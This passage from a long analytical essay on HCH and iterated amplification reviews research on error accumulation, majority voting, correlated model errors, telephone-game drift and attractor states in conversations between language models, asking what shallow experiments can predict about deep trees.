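HCH nodes are isolated in the same way, which counts in the experiment's favor. But isolation removes only the shortcuts that rely on information a node can't see. The models were trained on computations in which every sub-answer was correct, so nothing taught them to check one, and a node trained this way might accept every sub-answer it receives. This would do little harm in a shallow tree, where nearly all the sub-answers would be right, but it could be disastrous in a deep tree, where mistakes and persuasive nonsense have had many levels in which to appear. Researchers could test for this by replacing some of the returned digits with wrong ones and checking whether any node detects the errors.

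Isolation can also hide the overall impression, as it did in the study of deception detection, but arithmetic has no overall impression to lose.

Some evidence suggests that the result extends to more practical agents. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (October 2026) cites work by Gandhi and colleagues in which a model trained on shallow recursion also performed in deeper trees. The paper treats depth as another way to turn more computation into better results, alongside longer reasoning and more attempts.

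It also points out that rewarding such an agent when its subtasks succeed doesn't show whether they were the right subtasks. A node could split a question badly, receive excellent answers to all the parts, and still be unable to answer the original. Judging every node separately would help, but the work grows with the number of nodes.

The proposed solution has the model evaluate its own work. While searching the tree, the model produces several candidate answers to a subtask, scores them against a list of criteria and passes the highest-scoring one up. This improved the final results without further training. It also adds the kind of selection that worried Wentworth, since an answer reaches the top only if it scored well at every level. An experimenter could compare the scores with actual success at depths one to four. If the scores keep rising while success levels off, the model is selecting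 for something other than correct answers.

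## Million-step runs and error correction by voting

In November 2025, a small language model made 1,048,575 moves in a row without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the run, which is the strongest evidence so far that a very long computation by unreliable workers can succeed.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution in one go mostly managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

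### One move per call

Meyerson and colleagues had the model make one move per call. Each input contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a fixed procedure, which alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model returned its move and the new position, which were passed to the next call. This is a chain like Ought's relay, but with over a million turns. The position passed between calls is always a list of 20 numbers, whereas one relay player had to read ten pages of notes.

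OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answered each question several times, and the software accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. The software also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, because a rambling reply is often a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. One rambling reply failed to account for disk 2 being underneath disk 1, listed three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept repeating itself until it ran out of space.

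### What a small lead achieves

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right one wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the chance of getting through the whole puzzle without an error is about 1 in 10^4577. A lead of three cuts the failure rate to one move in 970,000, which is still slightly too high for a million moves. A lead of four cuts it to one in 96 million. The chance of a perfect run is then:

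| Lead required | Each vote 90% right | 99% right | 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |
| 2 | practically zero | practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | practically zero | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | practically zero | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A 20-level tree with five subquestions per node has about 10^14 nodes. By the same formula, a lead of eight would give this tree about a 99 percent chance of having no wrong answer at any node, and would take about eight votes per node. As long as every vote is 99 percent reliable and the votes are independent, the number of nodes alone is therefore a weak argument against deep trees.

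### Why a short test was enough

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a random sample of moves. The error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. They calculated that GPT-4.1-mini needed a three-vote lead for a 95 percent chance of success, which implies that it got at most about one move in 270 wrong. They also ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. The full run was about a hundred times as long as this test, and it succeeded as predicted.

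The puzzle made this prediction unusually easy. All the moves are alike, and every prompt included the procedure, so the model didn't have to work out how to split the task. The experimenters could also test moves from any part of the run, because a program can compute the correct position at move 800,000 without running the model on the earlier moves. Deep HCH trees can't be sampled this way, because nobody can write down what a sub-answer would look like after 15 levels.

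The sample contained no repeated mistakes in 10,000 moves, which is compatible with about 300 of them in the whole puzzle. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than the one or two times expected if errors were independent, although discarding suspicious replies removed some of these cases. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong replies printed for this move, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2.

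The right answer won that vote, but if 60 percent of the replies had made the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes would have produced the right move only 23 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten only 2 percent. Voting lowers accuracy on steps where most replies make the same mistake.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a small tree in which the model found the splits itself. Some calls proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated to a depth of five. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95 percent of the products of six-digit numbers. This tree is closer to HCH than the million-move chain, though there are well-known ways to split a multiplication.

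### A puzzle with a few hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n checkers have to swap places. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even the largest version they tried is thousands of times shorter than the 20-disk puzzle. They again put the strategy in the prompt, asked for one move at a time and required a lead of three votes. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, completed the following share of its runs. The last column shows a method they developed to fix the failures:

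| Checkers per side | Moves | One move at a time, with voting | Predicting eight moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

An experimenter who tested only n = 14 would have seen a perfect score and had no warning that n = 15 fails every time. Length doesn't explain this, because n = 16 takes longer and nearly always works. Pushkin and Abbé found that the model's error rate was near zero on most moves but above 50% on a few. GPT-5.2 typically wrote one checker too many when copying a long row of identical ones. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi have numbers, which makes such slips less likely. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help too, which would mean that notation matters more than the length of the task, but they haven't tested this.

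Their method starts from slightly earlier positions and has the model predict eight moves from each. On the hardest move with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move, 74 percent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The extra context corrected a mistake that more votes could not. The method used about five times as many tokens as ordinary voting up to n = 16, and 21 times as many at n = 17. An HCH node could do something similar by asking its copies the same question in several different contexts, though each copy would have more to read.

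A chain of isolated calls also can't undo a mistake that wins the vote, since later calls receive only the resulting position. Ought's relay players could see all the earlier work, and a bug still went uncorrected through 41 players.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Isolation does prevent another kind of failure. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them in the main test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns.

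To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more errors when more of their earlier answers were wrong, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. For a model that self-conditions, the error rate in the first few turns underestimates the error rate at turn 100.

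Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning models are trained to succeed at tasks rather than to produce likely text, and because they work out each turn afresh. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432, whereas large models without reasoning couldn't manage more than six.

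An HCH node starts without a history, so it never sees its own past mistakes. But it reads answers from copies of itself, which may look like its own earlier work. If bad sub-answers make a node more careless about everything else, the error rate per node will rise with depth. An experimenter could check this in a two-level tree by planting errors in some sub-answers and counting new errors in the parts of the parent's answer that don't depend on them.

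Errors can still add up without self-conditioning. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) had models write out the first moves of a ten-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle with shuffled labels. As the task got longer, the models' accuracy fell along the curve expected from small random errors, which suggests that they weren't losing the ability to reason. Voting is well suited to correcting small random errors.

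### Copies that make the same mistake

Reasoning stops a model from repeating its earlier errors, but it may make voting less effective. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared 74,944 answers from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

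*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated errors weaken a vote. If the errors of N voters have an average correlation of ρ, the vote is worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6, and no number of votes can count as more than 3.3. Giving each voter a different problem-solving strategy seemed the natural remedy for competition mathematics, but it didn't help.

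Questions that most voters would get wrong are a worse problem than a shortage of effective votes. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that correlation only increases the number of votes needed, as long as the right answer has a majority among the possible voters on every question. If most of them would choose the wrong answer on some questions, the failure rate has a floor that no number of votes can lower. Suppose one HCH question in a thousand has a wrong answer that 60 percent of the copies would choose. A 20-level tree would then contain about 100 billion wrong answers even if every node consulted a million voters. The earlier calculation, in which a lead of eight was enough, included no such questions.

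These questions are common in difficult subjects. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting made small models less accurate on most of the problems in a hard science test, and two lightweight methods of spotting those problems in advance didn't prevent the loss. HCH nodes are supposed to get much easier questions, where errors may be closer to random slips. But someone near the top of the tree still has to combine the subanswers into an answer to a hard question, which may not be easy.

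Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports agreement of 87 percent on its test. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote did not always select its answer.

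*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same problem among models that judge other models' work. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. But Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with mostly different moves in the checkers puzzle. A mixed group may therefore catch copying slips more easily than shared misconceptions. HCH can't use a mixed group because its nodes are copies of one mind. Charlie Steiner also saw this uniformity as a source of attractors.

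### Christiano's reliability amplification

Errors add up with depth, so in 2016 Christiano proposed alternating between making a group of copies more capable and making it more reliable. He called the second step reliability amplification.

In his proposal, three copies discuss a decision and each suggests an action. They then vote on which suggestions they approve of, and the group picks at random among the most approved. Let ε be the small chance that a copy is bad. Exactly one copy is bad with probability about 3ε, and two or more are bad with probability about 3ε², so nearly all the danger comes from cases with one bad copy. If the two good copies can't recognize the bad suggestion, the group picks it a third of the time, and the failure rate is back at ε. The scheme works only if good copies can tell good suggestions from bad ones better than chance.

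Voting was simpler in the Towers of Hanoi run because each position has one correct next move and the software could count identical replies. Most questions have many acceptable answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy choosing at random. If copies with different good answers can't recognize each other's as good, no amount of voting gets the failure rate below 1 percent. A series of decisions is harder, since each copy may have its own plan, and the others must understand that plan well enough to continue it if the copy fails. The scheme also fails if the bad copy is much more capable than the good ones and can sway the discussion.

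How well voting would work in a deep tree depends on each node's error rate. Suppose every question goes to three copies, and each copy sends five subquestions to its own part of the tree. A copy gives a bad answer if it makes a mistake or receives any bad sub-answer. The group's answer is bad if at least two copies give bad answers. Mistakes are independent.

| Depth | Each copy errs 1% of the time | 2% | 5% |
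|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.4% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.9% | nearly 100% |
| 15 | 0.04% | 12% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.04% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The threshold error rate is about 1.75 percent. Below it, voting removes errors faster than the tree adds them, so the group's answers are reliable at any depth. At 2 percent, the group's answers are more than 99 percent reliable after ten levels, but almost always wrong by level 17. A team that stopped at level five would see error rates of 0.04 percent in a tree below the threshold and 0.4 percent in the tree at 2 percent, and could easily conclude that both were reliable.

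Measuring a single copy's error rate is a better test. Distinguishing a 2 percent error rate from the threshold takes about 20,000 answers, which is feasible with language models. More voters per question would raise the threshold and leave a larger safety margin. But all of this assumes that copies make mistakes independently. A commenter pointed out to Christiano that if copies are very likely to fail on a particular question, his scheme makes failure even more likely. He leaves such cases to security amplification.

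*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a similar theory for networks with many layers, and treats the million-step run as a case where checking at every step keeps errors close to zero. The theory assumes that a failing agent gives no answer. It doesn't cover debate between agents, where a message can be persuasive but wrong.

### Measurements in teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) measured how errors spread in 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing the work, with at most four agents in a team. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked separately, and by 4.4 in teams with a coordinator that could check the work. These factors come from the text of the agents' work and don't measure how often the teams failed. Success depended much more on the task. Compared with a single agent, teams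 with a coordinator did 81 percent better on financial analysis, while teams whose members worked separately did 70 percent worse on a planning game where each step depends on the last.

The researchers also fitted a formula to these results. It correctly predicted the best way of organizing the work in 87 percent of held-out cases but explained only 37 percent of the variation in performance. Small tests can therefore be decent at identifying the better design even when they predict its performance poorly.

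*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked how single errors spread through teams of agents arranged as a star, a chain of layers or a fully connected group. A simple infection model reproduced the spread fairly closely. In that model, an error spreads if agents pass it on faster than they drop it, after accounting for how many others each agent is connected to. This condition resembles the threshold for persuasive messages in HCH.

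The most encouraging result for shallow experiments comes from *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They measured how individual agents respond to errors in what they read, then used this to calculate how errors would spread through the whole system. They tested the method with three Qwen models, six ways of organizing the agents and ten sets of questions. The predicted ranking of the systems by vulnerability had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.47 for a formula fitted directly to the systems' overall results.

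So measuring single nodes can work better than extrapolating from whole systems. But ranking trees correctly isn't enough for HCH. In the illustration above, the tree whose copies err 1 percent of the time is more reliable than the 2 percent tree at every depth. An experimenter could rank the two correctly without noticing that one collapses before level 20.

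## Message chains and populations of language models

Charlie Steiner's account of attractors was speculation about simulated people. Researchers have since looked for attractors by passing texts from one language model to the next, as in the game of telephone.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They ran five chains for each combination of 20 starting texts, three instructions and six models, for a total of 1,800. Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

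Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero. Positivity hardly changed when the models rephrased the texts, but it shifted when they wrote more freely. GPT-3.5 and the smaller of two Llama 3 models made the texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer.

To measure how strongly a chain pulls texts towards an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line:

value after 50 steps = I + s × starting value

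If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to the value I/(1 − s), called the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s, so a strength of 0.8 means that 50 steps remove 80 percent of the distance to the attractor. If each step removes the same share of the remaining distance, that share is about 3 percent, which is easy to miss in a one-step test.

There was an attractor for every model, instruction and property. This is a weak result, because s is below 1 whenever the final texts vary no more than the starting ones and don't match them perfectly. The differences in strength are more informative. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties. Fitting a single line can also be misleading. The Llama 3 texts split into two groups by positivity,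 so the attractor's calculated position may lie between them, where there are few texts.

The first step of a chain often failed to predict the last. Models preserved a text's difficulty in the first step but changed it dramatically over many steps. The ranking of models could also reverse. When models took inspiration from texts, Mistral's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Yu and colleagues had ranked teams of agents fairly well from measurements of single agents, but they measured how agents respond to what other agents write. In the telephone game, only the first model reads a text by a person, and the rest read texts by models, so the first step is a poor sample of the other 49. Perez and colleagues predicted step 50 better from the first ten steps, though they judged the match by eye.

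*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well facts survive repeated translation. Small models translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked how many statements still agreed with the original. One news story was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock caused an explosion. Llama lost facts from news articles about 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French.

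Much of the loss of accuracy could happen early. In the most complicated chains, where each round passed through four other languages, only 5.4 percent of the statements were still correct after ten rounds, and 4 percent after 100, so a ten-round test would have shown nearly all of the loss.

Accuracy also depended on how random the models' output was. With almost no randomness, the texts lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed about as accurate, presumably because the model had reached a wording that another round of translation hardly changed. With the most randomness, accuracy kept falling. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also helped.

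### When one step predicts the rest

A small example shows what an experimenter needs to measure. Suppose that every message is of type A or type B. Someone who reads an A writes another A with probability 0.99, and someone who reads a B writes an A with probability 0.05. If the first message is a B, the probability of an A after d steps is

5/6 × (1 − 0.94^d)

This is the formula used earlier for sad answers, with different numbers.

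| Steps | Probability of an A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 83% |

The limit is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 83 percent, and the distance to it halves about every 11 steps. An experimenter who saw only the first step would find that 95 percent of readers preserve a B, and might conclude that B is stable.

One step is enough if the experimenter measures it from every starting point. Let P be the table of one-step probabilities, with a row for each type of message a person might read and a column for each type they might write. If x(0) lists the probabilities of each type at the start, then after d steps they are

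x(d) = x(0) P^d

If each row of the table misplaces at most a share ε of its probability, the prediction after d steps is wrong by at most dε. For example, if each row is accurate to within 0.1 percentage points, a prediction for 20 steps is accurate to within 2 points.

But short chains from one starting point can leave parts of the table almost empty. In 1,000 two-step chains that begin with a B, only about 50 of the second readers receive an A. There is a 60 percent chance that all 50 write another A, which would suggest that every chain eventually reaches A and stays there. Giving an A directly to 1,000 readers works much better. About ten of them would write a B, which puts the limit between 73 and 91 percent.

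Rare types of message are harder to test for. Suppose one in a thousand readers of an A writes a message of type C, and everyone who reads a C writes another. Less than 1 percent of chains have reached C after 20 steps, but half have after about 850, and eventually all of them will. A test that gives an A to 1,000 readers has a 37 percent chance of never producing a C. Missing C matters little for a tree with 20 levels, but a lot for the ideal HCH, whose depth has no limit.

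The choice of starting points matters in practice too. The post *Mapping LLM attractor states* sorted conversations with DeepSeek V3 into five clusters. One consisted of "sensual" conversations, probably because about a fifth of the starting conversations were close to pornographic. The post warns that the five clusters don't cover every attractor the model may have.

The calculation also assumes that the next message depends only on the type of the last one, and that the table is the same at every step. The first assumption fails if a type contains messages that people respond to differently. In the telephone game, a text by a person and an equally toxic text by a model may lead to different results, so a table based on toxicity scores alone could give wrong predictions.

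In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out the limit for a chain of learners who reason by Bayes' rule. Each learner sees data d produced by the previous learner, who holds the hypothesis h′. The learner combines the data with a prior p(h), which says how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand, and adopts a hypothesis at random in proportion to its updated probability. If all the learners share the same prior, the chain converges to that prior. The reason is that hypotheses distributed according to the prior stay that way at the next step:

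Σ p(h | d) p(d | h′) p(h′) = Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h)

The first sum is over h′ and d, and the second is over d. As long as the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it converges to the prior wherever it started, so you can't tell from the last learner's belief what the first one knew.

The two-type example is almost exactly such a chain. It arises if every learner gives A a prior probability of 5/6 and each message is right 99.1 percent of the time. Each message adds little error, but the chain still converges to 83 percent A even if the truth was B. More reliable messages only delay this. If they are right 99.9 percent of the time, the distance to the limit halves about every 96 steps instead of every 11, and a tree with 20 levels keeps most of the original information.

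The limit also depends on how learners choose between hypotheses. If they always adopt the more probable one instead of choosing at random, they believe every message in this example and the chain settles at 50 percent. *Searching for Structure* (2024) starts from the related idea that cultural transmission can turn weak biases into strong effects.

Copies of one person share a prior exactly, so HCH meets the theorem's shared-prior condition better than any human society does. But besides passing on beliefs, its nodes can bring in new evidence by looking up a treaty or redoing a calculation, so the answer at the top doesn't have to drift back to what the person would have guessed.

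### Models talking to copies of themselves

In May 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which it connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most of the conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training.

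When the copies were free to end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they hadn't reached the bliss. A test of that length would have shown the conversation's direction, but hardly that it would end in spirals and silence.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a possible explanation by the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy reflects a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tendencies and the increases compound. That would fit Steiner's guess that the strongest attractors are exaggerated versions of ordinary behavior.

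The pattern was less common in automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific task or role, where about 13 percent of conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. If the chance were the same at every turn, it would be about 0.3 percent per turn, and 2 percent of seven-turn conversations and three-quarters of 500-turn conversations would reach that state. The chance probably isn't constant, since both copies read a conversation that gets longer with every turn.

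In April 2026 Anthropic published results for newer models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The bliss appeared in 32 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of the conversations with models from the 4.5 generation onward, which had other end states. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66 percent of its conversations, and Opus 4.6 did so in 57 percent. Claude Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55 percent of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't stop.

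Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, disagree with Anthropic about which models still show the bliss attractor. They ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models and found it in four, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Different definitions probably explain at least part of the disagreement. Anthropic describes long sequences of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model look for "spiritual/meditative convergence" or "symbolic compression". An exchange of single emoji might count under the second definition but not the first. Experimenters therefore need to define an attractor before they can say whether a new model still has it.

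Reaching an attractor doesn't necessarily make a model behave worse. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models harmful requests after these conversations, and those that had room to improve responded safely more often than before. The improvement was larger after conversations that reached the bliss, but these came largely from different models than the conversations that didn't, so it is unclear whether the bliss itself made a difference. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer.

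Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model debated copies of itself and, in separate runs, other models. The debates between copies began similarly for every model, but each model gradually moved towards its own typical way of talking. The ends of a model's debates resembled each other more than they resembled the ends of any other model's. This also happened when the copies had no side to defend.

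When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24 percent closer together than when each had debated itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way towards its partners' usual style, while GPT-4.1 nano moved two-thirds of the way. Replacing some of HCH's copies with different people, as one of Steiner's commenters suggested, might therefore shift its attractors towards those of the members who adapt least.

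The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes how hard it can be to prevent an attractor with instructions. Two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to start designing procedures, whatever the opening. When their instructions prohibited frameworks, protocols and decision trees, they began with a natural conversation about busy, unsatisfying days but had built a branching decision system by turn 22. When the instructions also told them to talk about climbing, they stayed on the subject in all three runs, though they analyzed falls as chains of causes, much as GPT-5.2 usually analyzes procedures.

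The post also tests saved versions of OLMo, an open model, from different stages of its training. Late in the first stage after pretraining, all five conversations got stuck repeating text word for word. The next stage made them varied again. Late in the final stage, four of the five ended in lines like "Just being. Together." This is a problem for iterated amplification, which trains a new model every round, because a test of the model from round three may reveal little about the attractors of the model from round four.

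*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. The Claude models always stopped making changes soon, but GPT-4o almost never did, because it kept replacing the words it used. If the meaning stayed roughly the same, GPT-4o's behavior is the case Steiner had in mind when he said he cared about properties that persist, not exact repetition.

### A group bias that single models don't show

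*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) studied groups of 24 copies of a model. In each round, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last five rounds, but its instructions didn't mention the group. The groups still settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds per copy.

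Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first turn. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 a choice of only two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, it picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By its third choice, it picked M 56.3 percent of the time.

The difference came from how the model reacted to its first two rounds. If it treated the letters equally, the two columns below would be the same:

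| First two rounds | Next choice | When that letter is M | When that letter is Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with this letter, then with the other | Returns to this letter | 85% | 45% |
| Fails with the other letter, then succeeds with this one | Stays with this letter | 100% | 99.6% |
| Succeeds with the other letter, then fails with it | Switches to this letter | 94% | 84% |
| Succeeds twice with this letter | Stays with this letter | 99.9% | 98.9% |

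All four differences favor M, and in the group they reinforce each other, because copies that meet M more often also succeed with it more often. The researchers conclude that testing isolated models isn't enough. But the table comes from a single model, tested with different histories. The first-turn test failed because it covered only the row with no history. For an HCH node, the equivalent mistake would be to test how a person answers questions without ever showing them sub-answers.

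In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the game almost guarantees agreement, because players who match narrow their options to the matching word. They also think the models may have recognized a well-known game and reproduced its usual outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that training data can shape such results, but maintains that emergent behavior in groups of models can still be studied.

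The objections are stronger against the claim that conventions emerge spontaneously than against the finding of a group bias. According to the original paper, the instructions didn't tell the copies how to use their history. And even if a model has learned that players usually agree in the end, that wouldn't obviously lead it to agree on M more often than on Q.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added copies that always used the other one. The whole group switched if there were enough of these committed copies, and otherwise both letters remained in use. The share needed depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with, and ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 (one copy in a group of 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed copies. Earlier experiments with people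 had found a threshold of about 25 percent.

These thresholds make it risky to extrapolate from a few stubborn nodes to many. An experimenter who found that a group resists one committed copy in ten would not know whether it resists three in ten. The thresholds also vary widely, so one measured with a particular model or pair of letters is a poor estimate for another.

There is some evidence from larger groups that moods often fail to spread. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analyzed almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Negative posts got many more replies than others, but most of the replies were neutral, and there was little evidence that negativity spread from day to day. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise found that agents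 hardly influenced each other, which it calls "interaction without influence".

*MoltNet* (2026) found more contagion over short distances. In a month of data on 148,000 agents, hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. But agents rarely escalated a conflict and usually dropped out instead. In the earlier model of persuasive messages, a hostile post has many readers but a low pass-on rate, so its spread probably stays below the threshold.

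An HCH node can't drop out this way, because it has to return an answer. These studies also measure ordinary posts, whereas the danger in HCH comes from the most contagious message among trillions. *MoltNet* did find a kind of selection. After a post got many upvotes, agents posted more, and their writing moved further from their declared personalities.

### What changes in a tree

A node in HCH reads several sub-answers, while a model in the telephone game reads one text. This can make drift either much slower or much faster. Suppose the lowest nodes all answer B, and every other node decides which type of sub-answer to follow, then writes an A with the same probabilities as before: 99 percent if it follows an A, and 5 percent if it follows a B. If sub-answers are independent, the probability of an A at the top depends on how nodes decide:

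| Levels | One sub-answer | Follows the majority of three | Follows an A if any of three is an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 22% | 6% | 99% |
| 20 | 59% | 6% | 99% |

The three kinds of node behave identically when all their sub-answers agree, so a one-level test can't distinguish them. At two levels, distinguishing the first two would take about 700 trees of each kind. A much easier test is to give people one A and two Bs. A person who follows the majority would write an A 5 percent of the time, and one who follows any A would do so 99 percent of the time, so a few dozen readings would be enough to distinguish them. The chain experiments never mix inputs like this, so by themselves they can't show whether a tree would correct a model's drift or accelerate it.

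The conversations also differ from HCH in that each copy reads everything both have written, while a node starts with only one question. Follow-up questions in strong HCH would give a node some of this history, and a node that exchanges 30 messages with a copy might be in much the same position as the two Claudes.

HCH nodes also have a task. Attractors were weaker when models had to rephrase a text than when they could continue it freely, and Claude reached the bliss state less often when it had a task. This favors HCH but makes small tests less informative, because the effect of a weaker attractor takes more levels to show. A two-level test may find nothing even if the effect is substantial by level 20.

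HCH consists of copies of a person, but models resemble people only in some respects. Perez and colleagues cite earlier chains in which models showed human-like preferences for stereotypes and for information about threats, but also a study in which their bias towards factual information differed from people's. The bliss comes from how particular versions of Claude respond to each other. Two copies of a careful researcher would presumably drift towards something else, which we can't predict from these experiments.
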